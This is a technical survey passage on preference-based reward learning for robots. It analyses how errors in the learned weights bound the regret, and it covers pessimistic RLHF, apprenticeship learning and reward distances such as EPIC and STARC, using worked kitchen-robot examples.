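When the estimate crosses the border of the user's region, the loss jumps, as Wilde and Alonso-Mora observed. The size of the jump depends on how far the user is from the border. In the kitchen example, it is 7 × |4/7 − p_user|. If the estimate lands on the wrong side, a user with p = .55 loses only .15, one with p = .5 loses .5, and one with p = .1 loses 3.3. A tiny error can therefore change the route only for a user who hardly minds which route is taken, and a large loss requires a large error. This limit does not hold in Theorem 1, where the two routes are so different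 that even a user very near the border loses a great deal.

Where the robot can vary its behaviour continuously, V may be a smooth curve. Suppose the robot carries the dishes at speed v, which takes 1/v minutes and carries a risk of v. With weights (w₁, w₂) on time and risk, the speed that minimizes their weighted sum is √(w₁/w₂). For a user with weights (.5, .5), that speed is 1 and the weighted sum is 1.

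| Estimate | Planned speed | User's cost | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (.4, .6) | .816 | 1.0206 | .0206 |
| (.45, .55) | .905 | 1.0050 | .0050 |
| (.49, .51) | .980 | 1.0002 | .0002 |

On a smooth curve, halving the weight error divides the loss by about four. A small change in the weights changes the plan's features by a similarly small amount, so ‖Δ‖ is at most some constant L times ‖w_user − w'‖. Substituting this into the first bound, regret ≤ ‖w_user − w'‖ · ‖Δ‖, gives regret ≤ L · ‖w_user − w'‖². The general bound doesn't capture this because it replaces ‖Δ‖ with D. L measures how sharply the plan's features change with the weights, and no such L exists where the features jump.

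Continuous controls don't guarantee that the loss changes smoothly with the weight error. In 2020, Wilde and colleagues drew 3,000 random weight vectors for a simulated car with continuous states and actions. The weight errors were spread evenly, but the errors in the cost of the resulting paths fell into a few clusters, almost as if the car had only a few paths to choose from.

### A few weight vectors for every possible user

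Botros and colleagues also prove that, for a fixed estimate, the regret is a convex function of the user's weights. A convex function on a region with flat sides takes its largest value at a corner. If the user's answers have narrowed the true weights down to such a region, the robot can run the planner at the corners to find the most its plan could lose.

Suppose the robot knows that the kitchen user puts between .3 and .6 of the weight on length, and it plans with .45. It goes round the table. A user at .3 would lose nothing and a user at .6 would lose .2, so no user in between would lose more than .2. This limit needs no assumption about angles or diameters, but it depends on the particular kitchen, so the robot has to repeat the check in the next one.

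Botros and colleagues mainly aim to prepare a robot for users it has no information about yet. Their algorithm picks a small set of weight vectors and plans a trajectory for each, so that the set contains a nearly optimal trajectory for every possible user. Evenly spaced weights work poorly because many of them lie in the same equivalence region and produce the same trajectory, while a narrow band of weights elsewhere may produce several quite different trajectories.

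The algorithm starts with the trajectories that are best for each feature alone, then computes upper and lower limits on the lowest achievable cost at all the weights in between. The trajectories found so far give the upper limit, since the robot can always use one of them. The lower limit follows from concavity, because the lowest achievable cost is never below the flat surface through the costs already computed. A linear program finds the weights at which the gap between the limits is widest. The algorithm runs the planner there, adds the resulting trajectory to the set, splits the surrounding region into smaller ones and repeats. The widest remaining gap is an upper bound on the regret of the best trajectory in the set, for any user. The algorithm can stop after a fixed number of planner runs or when the gap falls below a chosen value.

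The two-route kitchen needs three runs of the planner. The planner returns the way round when only risk counts, at a cost of 2, and the direct route when only length counts, at a cost of 4. After these two runs, the gap between the upper and lower limits is widest at p = 4/7, where it is 1.71. A third run there finds no route with a lower cost than the two already known, so the lower limit rises to meet the upper one everywhere, and the two routes are enough for every user.

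In tests on Dubins paths with three features and random goals, the new method took three samples beyond the starting ones and reached a median regret of .17 and a cost 1.08 times the optimum. Ten evenly drawn samples did worse, with a regret of .23 and a cost 1.16 times the optimum. With two features, the new method's regret fell to zero by the tenth sample. With four, three of its samples did about as well as ten evenly drawn ones.

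Botros and colleagues also used the sampled trajectories as the options in preference learning. In each of ten rounds, a simulated user who made no errors chose between two trajectories. With evenly drawn samples, the learner often stopped improving because the set contained no trajectory that suited the user. Even an accurate estimate of the weights could not have helped in those cases, and enlarging the set did not solve the problem. With the new samples, the final errors were small.

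The guarantee applies to the best member of the set, and the robot still has to identify that member. The guarantee also assumes that the planner always returns the exact optimum.

### Weight errors and losses in an allocation task

We can only learn from data how close real losses come to these ceilings. For a comparison from outside robotics, Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, study automated rules for decisions such as who should receive a donated kidney. In their model, a person values a rule by a weighted sum of its scores on several priorities. The weights are positive and add up to 1, and two rules' scores on any one priority differ by at most 1.

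Their lemma shows that the regret is at most 2ε if the ℓ1 error, the sum of the absolute errors in the weights, is at most ε. In the proof, the score under the learned weights can be up to ε too high for the rule they select and up to ε too low for the truly best rule, which together can add up to 2ε. The argument at the start of this section gives a bound half as large, because every entry of Δ lies between −1 and 1, so (w_user − w') · Δ is at most ε.

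Flanigan and Si also calculate the exact worst case for a given pair of weight vectors when each option's features can take any values between 0 and 1. It is the largest value of w_user · δ over all differences δ with entries between −1 and 1 for which w' · δ ≤ 0. For w_user = (.5, .5) and w' = (.4, .6), the lemma gives .4, its halved version .2, the angular bound .196 and the exact calculation .167. The simple bounds are therefore fairly close to the actual loss when the options are the worst possible.

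Weight errors cause much less loss when the options are drawn at random. In the simulations, 40 simulated people each had a different weight vector, and each decision was among five candidates described by five features. The learner assumed that people answer comparisons according to the Boltzmann model. The simulated people did so when they had a clear preference, but not when they were torn or indifferent.

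| What the person did when undecided | Average regret | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|
| Flipped a coin | .5% | 21% |
| Went by the feature that mattered most to them | 1.1% | 17% |
| Chose the candidate most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

The average loss is a share of the typical gap between the best and worst candidates, and the worst-case loss is a share of the largest possible gap. The ℓ1 errors behind these figures ranged from .28 to .48, or 14% to 24% of the maximum of 2. By the lemma, the loss on a single decision could be as high as .56 of the largest gap for the smallest error and .96 for the largest. The worst-case losses observed were between .17 and .39, and the loss on an ordinary decision was almost zero.

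The order of the rows differs between the two columns. People who relied on their most important feature pushed the estimate further along a direction they already cared about, so its mistakes favoured candidates with a quality they valued. Coin flips pushed the estimate in no particular direction, which did less harm on average but made more harm possible when the set of candidates was badly chosen. Flanigan and Si report that the cosine between the true and learned weights closely tracked the average regret. This gives some support for alignment as a measure when the options are random and varied, which they are not for a robot in one kitchen.

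Letting people say they were undecided reduced both kinds of error. In one setting, 25 questions brought the ℓ1 error below .05 and the average regret to .03%. A learner that forced a choice had an average regret of 1.2% after the same number of questions, even though its simulated people answered exactly as it assumed. These gains depend on the simulated people reporting their indecision accurately, and Flanigan and Si point out that real people might overuse the option to save effort.

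The paper also gives an example in which the learner never reaches a small weight error. A person puts 90% of the weight on treating two people equally across a series of cases and 10% on favouring a relative. Whether giving the next case to the relative promotes equality depends on who got the others, so the person's answer about one case in isolation reflects only the family preference. A learner that scores every case separately can fit all the answers perfectly, conclude that only family matters and always favour the relative. This gives a regret of .85, close to the .90 of the worst possible rule. The lemma still holds, but the ℓ1 error is 1.8, and the learner cannot detect this error from the answers.

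### Behaviour close to an expert's without the expert's weights

The regret is the product of the user's weights and a difference in features. The bounds above allow this difference to be as large as D and require accurate weights. Abbeel and Ng instead make the difference small, so the weights hardly matter.

An expert's demonstrations of a task give an estimate of the expert's feature expectations μ_E. Suppose the robot finds a policy whose feature expectations μ are within ε of μ_E. Then for any weight vector w of length at most 1, the robot's and expert's policies differ in value by |w · μ − w · μ_E| ≤ ‖w‖ · ε ≤ ε. The expert's true weights are one such vector, so the robot performs within ε of the expert under those weights, even without knowing them.

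The algorithm estimates weights as it runs. It starts with a random policy and looks for the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin. If that margin is at most ε, it stops. Otherwise it plans an optimal policy for those weights, adds it to the collection and repeats the search. When it stops, at least one policy in the collection is within ε of the expert, and a person can identify it by watching the policies run. The robot can instead choose a policy at random at the start of each run, with probabilities that bring the average features within ε of the expert's. The guarantee then applies to the average over runs.

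In a simpler version of the algorithm, the weights at each step are the difference between μ_E and the nearest mixture of policies found so far. They reflect where the robot still differs from the expert, which need not be what the expert cares about most. Abbeel and Ng state that the algorithm may not recover the true reward.

Abbeel and Ng's driving experiment shows that learned weights can match a driver's intentions only loosely even when the learned policy imitates the driving well. One of the researchers drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles, and the algorithm imitated all five recognisably. In one style, the driver stayed in the middle lane and ignored other cars. The learned policy also spent all its time there and had collisions at nearly the same rate, .054 against .060. Yet its weights penalised the right lane almost twice as heavily as the left, −.51 against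 −.28, although the style included no such preference. In the most careful style, the driver preferred the middle lane to the left one, but the two weights were almost equal, at .0078 and .0077. Nobody wrote down true weights for these styles, so Abbeel and Ng could compare only the behaviour.

They also prove that the algorithm finishes in a number of rounds roughly proportional to k / ((1 − γ)²ε²), and calculate how many demonstrations are enough. By their formula, about 10 million demonstrations would give 95% confidence of coming within 1 point of the expert on the 64-region grid, where no policy can earn more than 100 points. In the experiment, a few demonstrations were enough to approach the expert's performance. The formula gives a sufficient number of demonstrations and, like the angular bound, is far more conservative than a typical case requires.

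Later work uses the same principle. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) presents matching the expert's features as a substitute for recovering the true weights. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a variant framed as a game in which the learner chooses a policy and an adversary chooses the weights. *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe* (2019) states the goal as finding a policy that does at least as well as the expert under every reward function in the permitted class.

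The guarantee requires a limit on the length of the true weight vector. *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods* (2012) argues that it holds only if the method scales the features as the expert's true reward does. The tolerance, like the weights, depends on the units of the features. If the robot matches the number of broken cups to within 0.01 but a cup is worth 1,000 to the user, the user can still lose 10.

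Matching an expert's feature expectations within ε also guarantees only that the robot drives about as well as the expert, who may be mediocre. The bounds on weight error instead compare the robot with the best available trajectory. The match holds only in the environment where the expert gave the demonstration. On a road with different lanes and traffic, the old feature expectations may be unachievable or no longer desirable. The robot would then have to plan with the weights, and Abbeel and Ng offer no guarantee for that.

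## What limited or biased data do to the estimate and to the policy

The guarantees so far assume that the error in the weights is known. But a robot learning from a user gets a limited number of answers, which usually constrain some directions of the weight vector much better than others. An estimate can therefore fit the answers closely and still be wrong about the weights that determine the plan.

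### Errors that the questions cannot reveal

Most learners use maximum likelihood, which means choosing the weight vector under which the observed answers were most probable:

w' = arg max over w of Σᵢ log P(answer i given w)

Under the Boltzmann model, the probability of each answer depends on the reward weights w only through w · ψᵢ, where ψᵢ is the difference in features between the two options in question i. Moving w in a direction perpendicular to every ψᵢ changes none of these probabilities, so the answers contain no information about w in that direction.

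Suppose the robot keeps asking the user with weights (.5, .5) to choose between the two kitchen routes. The feature difference is (−3, 4), and from the answers the robot eventually learns that −3w₁ + 4w₂ = .5. The true weights satisfy this equation, but so do (4.5, 3.5) and (0, .125), so the robot can't tell which pair is right however many times it repeats the question. A user with weights (0, .125) would not mind a long route.

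Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, therefore measure the error e = w' − w_user in a norm weighted by the data:

‖e‖_Σ = √( (1/n) · Σᵢ (e · ψᵢ)² )

This weighted length is the typical error in the predicted reward difference, averaged over the n questions the learner asked. In the kitchen, the error (4, 3) has an ordinary length of 5 but a weighted length of zero. Zhu and colleagues have language models in mind, but they assume the reward is a weighted sum of known features, so their results also apply to a robot that chooses among trajectories.

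They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ and apart from a small correction that keeps the problem well behaved,

‖w' − w_user‖_Σ ≤ C · √( (d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n) )

where d is the number of features and C is a constant. The error halves when the number of answers quadruples. The factor γ is small when features and weights can be large, because a user who almost always gives the same answer reveals little about how much better the preferred option is. If the longest feature vector times the longest permitted weight vector is 5, for example, 1/γ is about 150, compared with 4 when that product is close to zero.

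The regret depends on the error along Δ, the difference in features between the user's best trajectory and the planned one. The data-weighted version of the earlier bound is

regret ≤ ‖w' − w_user‖_Σ · ‖Δ‖_Σ⁻¹

The second factor measures coverage, and it is large when few questions varied the features along Δ. Suppose Δ has length 1, a share p of the questions had a feature difference of exactly Δ, and the rest had differences perpendicular to it. The factor is then 1/√p, or 10 if p is 1%. If only one question out of n concerned this direction, the factor is √n. This cancels the 1/√n in the error bound, so asking more questions about other directions does not improve the guarantee.

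### One answer that decides the policy

Zhu and colleagues turn this into an example with four options, here called A to D, and true weights of (−1, .1, .9). All but one of the learner's n questions compare A with B, which reveals only the second weight. The remaining question compares B with C and is the only evidence about the first weight. C is better by 1 unit of reward, but under the Boltzmann model the user still picks B about 27% of the time.

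Maximum likelihood then makes the first weight as high as it can. Zhu and colleagues require the weights to sum to zero and their vector to have length at most 2, so with many comparisons of A and B the estimate approaches (1.36, .1, −1.46). If the user picks C instead, it approaches (−1.46, .1, 1.36).

| Option | Features | True reward | Estimated reward if the user picks B | Estimated reward if the user picks C |
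|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1, 0) | −.9 | 1.46 | −1.36 |
| B | (1, 0, 0) | −1 | 1.36 | −1.46 |
| C | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | (0, 1, 0) | .1 | .1 | .1 |

A greedy policy takes the option with the highest estimated reward. After the mistaken answer, it takes A and loses 1.0, so its expected loss with many comparisons is about 0.27. Zhu and colleagues prove that the expected loss is at least 0.1 for every n above 1.

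The weighted error shrinks as the theory predicts. If the second weight is exactly right, the weighted error after the mistaken answer is 2.36/√n, where n is the number of questions. That is .11 for 500 questions and .024 for 10,000, while the ordinary Euclidean error stays at 3.34.

This is consistent with the linear bound on regret in the previous section, which requires a small Euclidean error. Here the estimate points almost exactly opposite to the true weights, with an alignment of −.99. If the user had picked C, the alignment would have been above .999. Comparing the estimate with the true weights would reveal the failure, but the learner can measure only how well the estimate fits the answers, and the fit is good in both cases.

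### Scoring each option by its worst plausible reward

The remedy that Zhu and colleagues propose is to penalise options that the data say little about. If the weighted error is at most r, the pessimistic score of a trajectory T is

w' · (φ(T) − v) − r · ‖φ(T) − v‖_Σ⁻¹

The score of a trajectory T is the lowest reward that T could have, relative to a reference point v, under any weight vector within r of the estimate. The robot takes the trajectory with the highest score.

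For the four options, let v be the features of C and let r be 5/√n, which is wide enough here to include the true weights. The scores after the mistaken answer are as follows.

| Option | Estimated reward | Pessimistic score, n = 500 | Pessimistic score, n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.46 | −3.54 | −3.54 |
| B | 1.36 | −3.64 | −3.64 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | .1 | −.12 | .05 |

The penalty on A and B stays near 5 because only one question concerned their first feature. The penalty on D shrinks as the comparisons of A and B accumulate, although D never appears in a question. With 500 questions the robot takes C and loses 0.1. From about 2,500 questions onward it takes D, and the user's single answer about B and C no longer affects the choice.

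The general guarantee has a short proof. If the true weights lie within r of the estimate, no option's score exceeds its true reward, measured relative to v. The chosen option scores at least as high as the user's best option, so the regret is at most the best option's true reward minus the best option's score, which is at most 2r · ‖φ(T_user) − v‖_Σ⁻¹. The data therefore need to cover only the best option. The greedy policy lacks this guarantee because any poorly covered option might look best by chance.

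The reference point matters because comparisons only give information about differences between options. If two options have features (1, 1) and (1, 0), comparing them gives no evidence about the first weight. The coverage factor of either option can then grow without limit when measured from v = 0, even though the first weight doesn't affect the choice. It is at most 1 when measured from the other option's features. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as v.

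They also prove that no method can guarantee a loss below the coverage factor times √(d/n), up to a constant factor, on every problem with that coverage. The pessimistic guarantee extends to multi-step tasks in which the user compares whole trajectories, if the robot knows how its actions change the world. For learning from demonstrations, the bound also grows with the number of trajectories the expert could have chosen, which may be far larger than the number of features.

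Simulations of the four-option example used 10 to 500 questions, with 100 repetitions at each size. As the number of questions grew, the weighted error fell and the pessimistic policy's loss fell towards zero, but the greedy policy continued to fail.

Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, ran a similar simulation. Their four options have true rewards of −.1, −.09, −.29 and .01, and the learner never sees the fourth in a comparison. Over 100 runs, the estimation error fell as the number of comparisons grew, but the loss of the greedy policy stayed constant. Comparisons among the first three options constrain only two of the three weight directions. A learner that estimated both exactly and left the third direction at zero would choose the second option and lose .1, no matter how many comparisons it saw.

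Liu and colleagues also recommend a pessimistic policy, but this example shows how much such a policy can depend on the reference point from which features are measured. Their rule measures features from zero, so the fourth option's component in the unconstrained direction is 17.5 times smaller than that of the others, and it receives a much smaller penalty. If features were measured from one of the compared options instead, only the fourth would have any component in that direction, and a strict pessimistic rule would reject it even though it is the best. Pessimism protects against options that look good by accident, but it also rejects good options that the data don't cover.

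### Informative questions and informative teachers

A learner that can choose its own questions can improve the coverage. Zhu and colleagues suggest asking about the pair of options whose feature difference the earlier questions cover worst. Liu and colleagues choose both the question and the person who answers it to minimize the volume of the region of plausible weights.

The most consistent person is provably not always the most informative. Suppose one option is better by 1 unit of reward. An answer's Fisher information, the usual statistical measure, is .20 if the person picks the better option 73% of the time and .44 if they pick it 92% of the time. It is only .005 if they almost never err, because such a person would answer the same way whether the difference was 1 or 2.

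That ranking of teachers assumes the goal is to estimate the weights. A robot that only has to choose between these two options would learn more from the person who never errs, because that person's first answer shows which option is better. The best data for estimating the weights accurately can therefore differ from the best data for good behaviour.

### Learning the best option before learning the weights

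Greedy methods often work well in practice. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) offers the explanation that a learner can identify the best option long before it knows the rewards accurately.

In the two-route kitchen, for example, the user with weights (.5, .5) picks the way round 62% of the time, and the robot needs to know only which route the user picks more often. The probability that most answers favour the wrong route is about 10% after 25 answers, .5% after 100 and less than .02% after 200. After 200 answers, the typical error in the estimated reward difference is still about .15, almost a third of the true difference of .5.

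Kang studies learners that keep choosing at random while they collect comparisons. They favour options with high estimated rewards but stay close to a reference policy, so every option always has some chance of being selected. Kang measures regret only for the option that the learner ranks highest. If the learner works online, updating its estimate after every answer, the total regret stays below a fixed number however many rounds there are. If it instead receives a fixed set of n comparisons drawn from the reference policy, the expected regret falls exponentially with n. Earlier bounds on regret, which also cover the probabilities of all the other options, fall only as 1/n.

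The bound shrinks exponentially, but it can still shrink slowly. Suppose the data are pairwise comparisons, rewards lie between −1 and 1, and every reward function with the wrong best option has an average log-likelihood at least 0.01 below that of the true one. By Kang's formula, reducing the bound by a factor of e (about 2.7) takes about 9 million more comparisons.

These results are compatible with the greedy policy's failure in the four-option example, because Kang's comparisons cover every option that the learner ranks. In that example, the share of questions about the first weight was 1/n, so it shrank as the data grew. If the share had stayed at 10%, the chance of a wrong judgment about B and C would have fallen exponentially, and the greedy policy would have chosen D.

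Kang also assumes that the best option beats the runner-up by a fixed margin under every reward function the learner considers, including the false ones. This is a strong condition for linear rewards. In the kitchen example, a learner that considers all possible weights must include the case where four sevenths of the weight is on length and the two routes tie. More generally, whenever two weight vectors have different best options, some mixture of them produces a tie. The theorems therefore don't strictly apply to a learner that searches a continuous range of weights over which the best option changes.

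Kang's simulation violates the condition in this way but still produces the predicted pattern. It has six options, five-dimensional descriptions of the situation and 25 weights to learn. In 50 online runs at each of three settings, regret per round was essentially zero well before round 100. In the experiments with fixed data, an exponential curve fitted the decline in regret better than a 1/n curve (R² of .875 against .656).

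However, Kang chose the problem to have a clear best option. The program generated random problems until it found one, the 47th, in which the best option led by at least .2 in all 20,000 situations. The results may therefore be less favourable on problems where some choices are close.

### Ratings and comparisons

When a user gives each option a numerical rating, the learner can fit the ratings directly (pointwise learning) or fit the differences between ratings in the same situation (pairwise learning). Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) show in *Pointwise or Pairwise* that the better choice depends on the direction in which the data are sparse.

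Lee and colleagues allow a rating to include an amount that depends on the situation but not on the option. For example, a user may rate every robot route lower in a cramped kitchen. This amount cancels in a pairwise difference but can distort a pointwise estimate. They construct a case in which the greedy policy from pointwise learning keeps losing reward, while the one from pairwise learning reaches zero regret with a probability that approaches 1.

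Pairwise learning has a different weakness. It discards everything that could be learned by comparing ratings across situations. In a synthetic experiment with 200 situations and eight rated options in each, the true reward depended on only one feature of the options. The sampled options in each situation shared the same value of this feature, except that each had a small probability of taking the opposite value. When that probability was 2%, only about 15% of the situations contained both values, so pairwise learning had few comparisons that showed how the feature affected the reward.

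With no distortion from the situation, pointwise learning had lower regret than pairwise learning in all eight versions of the problem, at every nonzero probability tested. With the probability fixed at 2%, pairwise learning became the better method as the distortion grew.

Pointwise learning can also waste effort estimating weights that don't affect any decision. If a feature has the same value for every option in a situation and rarely varies between situations, the learner will estimate its weight poorly. That error doesn't change the ranking of the options, and pairwise learning doesn't estimate the weight at all.

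Lee and colleagues also tested linear scorers on responses from a language model, with 800 training prompts. Pairwise learning had lower average regret under all three sets of ratings when each prompt had at least 64 rated responses. With 512 responses per prompt, it reduced regret by 9.7%, 13.0% and 24.0%. Few users would rate even 64 routes through a kitchen, so these gains may not carry over to robots.

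### Mistaken beliefs about the world

So far the learner has known the features of every option. In many tasks it has to infer them. For example, a robot may not know how full a cup is or whether someone is about to step into its path. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, study a learner that uses an imperfect model to form beliefs about the hidden state, computes the features from those beliefs and then estimates the weights.

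The bound on the weight error has three parts. One shrinks as the number of comparisons grows, and another comes from the correction that keeps the estimation stable. The third comes from errors in the beliefs. More comparisons do not remove it, and reducing it requires a better model of the world. Because this is an upper bound, the actual error may be smaller.

Such an error can persist even with unlimited answers. Suppose the robot's beliefs make every risk look half as large as it is. A user with weights (.5, .5) chooses according to the real risks, so the robot eventually learns (.5, 1), for an alignment of .95. This does no harm while the robot plans with the same mistaken beliefs, because doubling the weight offsets halving the risk. But if an engineer corrects the beliefs without relearning the weights, the robot will accept two extra metres to avoid each point of risk, instead of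 one. The errors that Zolnouri and Cayci study vary with the history of each trajectory, so the learned weights would rarely offset them exactly.

An imperfect model adds a new error to the beliefs at every step. The bound stays finite only if old errors fade quickly enough, which requires that

(1 − κ_P) · (4 − 3κ_O) < 1

κ_P measures how much the possible next states overlap for two different starting states, and κ_O measures how much the observations from two different states overlap. Both run from 0 to 1. If κ_P is .7 and κ_O is .5, the left side is .75, and the accumulated belief error is at most four times the error added in one step. The condition fails in some ordinary cases, because κ_P is 0 whenever a hidden fact, such as what a cup contains, never changes during the task.

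### Mistaken beliefs about the user

The learner also needs a model of how the user's answers depend on the weights. If this model is wrong, more answers can make the robot more certain of a false conclusion. Suppose the kitchen robot always shows the direct route first, and the user favours whichever route comes first as if it were worth .6 more units of reward. The user then picks the way round only 47.5% of the time. A robot that doesn't allow for this habit will conclude that the user prefers the direct route, and the user will lose .5 units of reward on every trip. If the robot showed the routes in random order, the user would pick the way round about 61% of the time.

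Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) show in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that a small bias in behaviour can cause an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward if an adversary chooses the bias. They also identify conditions under which the error in the reward grows at most linearly with the error in the user model, so improving the model lowers the limit on the reward error.

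Skalse and Abate (2024) are less optimistic in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They object that Hong and colleagues measure the error by ℓ2 (Euclidean) distance, which can be tiny even when one set of weights reverses the other, as in the earlier example. They instead use a distance tied to the ranking of policies, and find that very mild mistakes in the user model can cause large errors.

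One such mistake is assuming a slightly wrong discount factor. For a person with discount factor γ, adding γF(next state) − F(current state) to the reward leaves the best behaviour unchanged, whatever function F is. For a learner that assumes γ', the same addition amounts to an extra reward of (γ − γ')F(next state). This extra reward can be arbitrarily large even if γ and γ' are nearly equal, because the person's behaviour doesn't limit the size of F.

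These are worst cases, and a wrong user model often does less harm. In Flanigan and Si's allocation study, for example, average regret stayed low even though the learner modeled undecided people incorrectly.

A plausible mistake can produce the worst possible behaviour. In a three-state task from Marklund and colleagues, this happens because the learner mistakes long-run value for immediate reward. Better coverage or more answers would not help in that task, because the result already assumes unlimited data that link all the states.

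Assuming that people compare steps by their long-run value would help. Zhu and colleagues consider a learner that makes this assumption and then takes the step with the highest estimated value. If the data cover all the weight directions well, this greedy policy performs well without pessimism. However, long-run values depend on how the environment works, so the robot cannot simply reuse them in a different environment.

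## Distances between reward functions that bound the loss, and transfer to new environments

Two very different reward functions can lead a robot to the same behaviour, and a good measure of error should give a distance of zero between them. Alignment does this when one weight vector is a positive multiple of the other, but not when the two differ by potential shaping, a change that arises when the robot earns its reward step by step.

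Suppose a robot must get from the kitchen to the table. It can leave by the front door, which opens at the table, for a reward of −3. Or it can take the side door into the hall for −1, then walk to the table for another −1. At the table it earns nothing more. With a discount factor γ of .9, the side-door route is worth −1 + .9 × (−1) = −1.9, which is better than −3. If each of the three steps has its own feature, the weights are the rewards.

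As in the earlier example of a wrong discount factor, shaping adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward of each step, where Φ(s) is a number called the potential of state s. Along a trajectory, the amount added on entering a state cancels the amount subtracted on leaving it, so only −Φ(starting state) remains. The total discounted reward of every trajectory from the kitchen therefore changes by the same amount, and the best trajectory stays the best.

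| Rewards (side door, hall to table, front door) | Value of side-door route | Value of front door | Alignment with the true rewards | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True: (−1, −1, −3) | −1.9 | −3 | 1 | side door |
| Potential of −100 in the hall: (−91, 99, −3) | −1.9 | −3 | .002 | side door |
| Potential of −10 in the kitchen: (9, −1, 7) | 8.1 | 7 | −.76 | side door |
| No shaping, small errors: (−1.5, −1.5, −2.8) | −2.85 | −2.8 | .98 | front door |

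The last estimate has by far the best alignment of the three, and it is the only one that costs the user anything.

Features of whole trajectories can hide the same redundancy. If a feature sums each step's progress towards the goal, without discounting, its total is the same for every route that reaches the goal. A learner can therefore give that feature any weight without changing the plan.

When an action has random outcomes, changing the reward for each outcome is also harmless if the average stays the same. For example, if the side door sticks half the time, a reward of −1 in either case is equivalent to −2 when it sticks and 0 when it opens. Skalse and colleagues call this redistribution. They use an earlier theorem that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order in a given environment exactly when they differ only by positive scaling, shaping and redistribution.

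### EPIC and DARD

Gleave and colleagues proposed Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) in 2020 as a distance that is blind to scaling and shaping. As Skalse and colleagues describe it, the calculation starts by removing any shaping. It replaces the reward of a step from s to s' with

C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') − (average reward on leaving s) + γ · (average reward on leaving s') − γ · (average reward overall)

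The averages are over actions and next states drawn from a distribution that the researcher fixes beforehand. In the table-laying task, if all states are equally likely and steps that the building doesn't allow have a true reward of 0, the step through the side door has a corrected reward of .53. Applying the hall's potential of −100 to every step lowers the side door's reward to −91 but leaves its corrected reward at .53.

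EPIC then divides each corrected reward function by its size to remove scaling, and takes half the Euclidean distance between the results. This equals √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between the two corrected rewards. The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, 1 for opposite ones and about .71 for uncorrelated ones. Its square has the same form as the rescaled weight error, (1 − α)/2, with ρ in place of α.

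The averages include steps that the robot can't take. Suppose an estimate matches the true rewards everywhere, except that it gives a reward of 50 for going from the table back to the hall, which is impossible in this task. The robot's behaviour is unaffected, but the EPIC distance is .70, about the same as for two unrelated rewards. Gleave and colleagues deliberately made EPIC independent of the environment's dynamics, and the reward of 50 would matter in a building where the robot could walk back to the hall.

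Wulfe and colleagues (2022) proposed the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD) for cases where the dynamics are known. It makes similar corrections but averages over the states that the robot's actions lead to. However, the last correction pairs a state the robot can reach from s with a state it can reach from s', and the robot may be unable to go from one to the other. Skalse and colleagues give an example with three states in a loop, where the robot moves to the next state whatever it does. Two rewards that are zero on every possible step and differ only on impossible ones can still have a positive DARD distance. Skalse and colleagues add that nobody has proved a regret bound for DARD, and that it is unclear whether the corrected reward ranks policies in the same order as the original.

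EPIC has a regret bound under which the loss is at most a constant times the size of the true reward function times the EPIC distance. Skalse and colleagues object that the size of a reward function may have little to do with how much can be lost. In the table above, the rewards (−91, 99, −3) form a vector of length 135, but the worst policy loses only 1.1 compared with the best, so a bound proportional to 135 can't rule out much. They prove that there is no environment in which EPIC bounds the loss as a share of the largest possible loss. They also prove that EPIC gives no lower bound on the loss, because it can assign a positive distance to two rewards that rank policies identically in every environment.

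EPIC's bound holds with the same constant for all possible dynamics over the same states and actions, which is an advantage for someone who doesn't yet know where the robot will work.

### STARC

The alternative that Skalse and colleagues propose is a family of distances called STARC, for Standardised Reward Comparison. They follow the same plan of correcting, scaling and comparing, but the correction must remove redistribution as well as shaping. One way to do this is to pick any fixed policy, calculate the long-run value V(s) of following it from each state, and define

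c(R)(s, a) = average over the next state s' of R(s, a, s') + γV(s') − V(s)

This is the amount by which taking action a once, and then returning to the fixed policy, beats following the fixed policy all along. If the fixed policy picks a door at random, the true rewards give .55 for the side door, −.55 for the front door and 0 for the walk from the hall. Both shaped versions in the table give exactly the same numbers. The estimate with an alignment of .98 gives −.025 and .025 for the doors. After scaling to length 1, the shaped rewards are at distance 0 from the true ones and this estimate is at distance 2, the largest possible. (With only one choice to make, the distance is always 0 or 2 unless there is a tie. In larger tasks it can take values in between.)

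Let J_user(π) be the expected total reward of policy π under the true reward, and let the range be the difference in J_user between the best and the worst policy. A distance d is sound if there is a constant U such that, whenever the estimate rates π₂ at least as highly as π₁,

J_user(π₁) − J_user(π₂) ≤ U · range · d

It is complete if there is a positive constant L such that, for any true reward and any estimate, some two policies satisfy

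J_user(π₁) − J_user(π₂) ≥ L · range · d

even though the estimate rates π₂ at least as highly as π₁. (The definition also requires a distance of zero between two rewards under which all policies are equally good.) Skalse and colleagues prove that every STARC distance is both sound and complete. They also prove that any two distances with both properties agree up to constant factors, so no other measure can improve on STARC by more than a constant.

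These bounds are possible because they measure the loss relative to the range. In the detour example for Wilde and Alonso-Mora's theorem, the range grew as fast as the loss, so the robot always lost the whole range. The STARC distance is 2 in every instance of that example, even though alignment is .98, because STARC compares the rewards of the available routes rather than only the weights. The theorem and the STARC bound are therefore compatible. The constants U and L are also specific to one environment, so a small distance in one kitchen does not guarantee a small loss in another.

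A small STARC distance is sufficient for good planning but, despite completeness, not necessary. Suppose three routes have true rewards of 3, 2 and 1 and estimated rewards of 3, 1 and 2. The STARC distance is 1, half the maximum, but the robot picks the best route and loses nothing. The lower bound holds for the second-best and worst routes, and the choice between them matters only if the robot's planner fails to find the best one.

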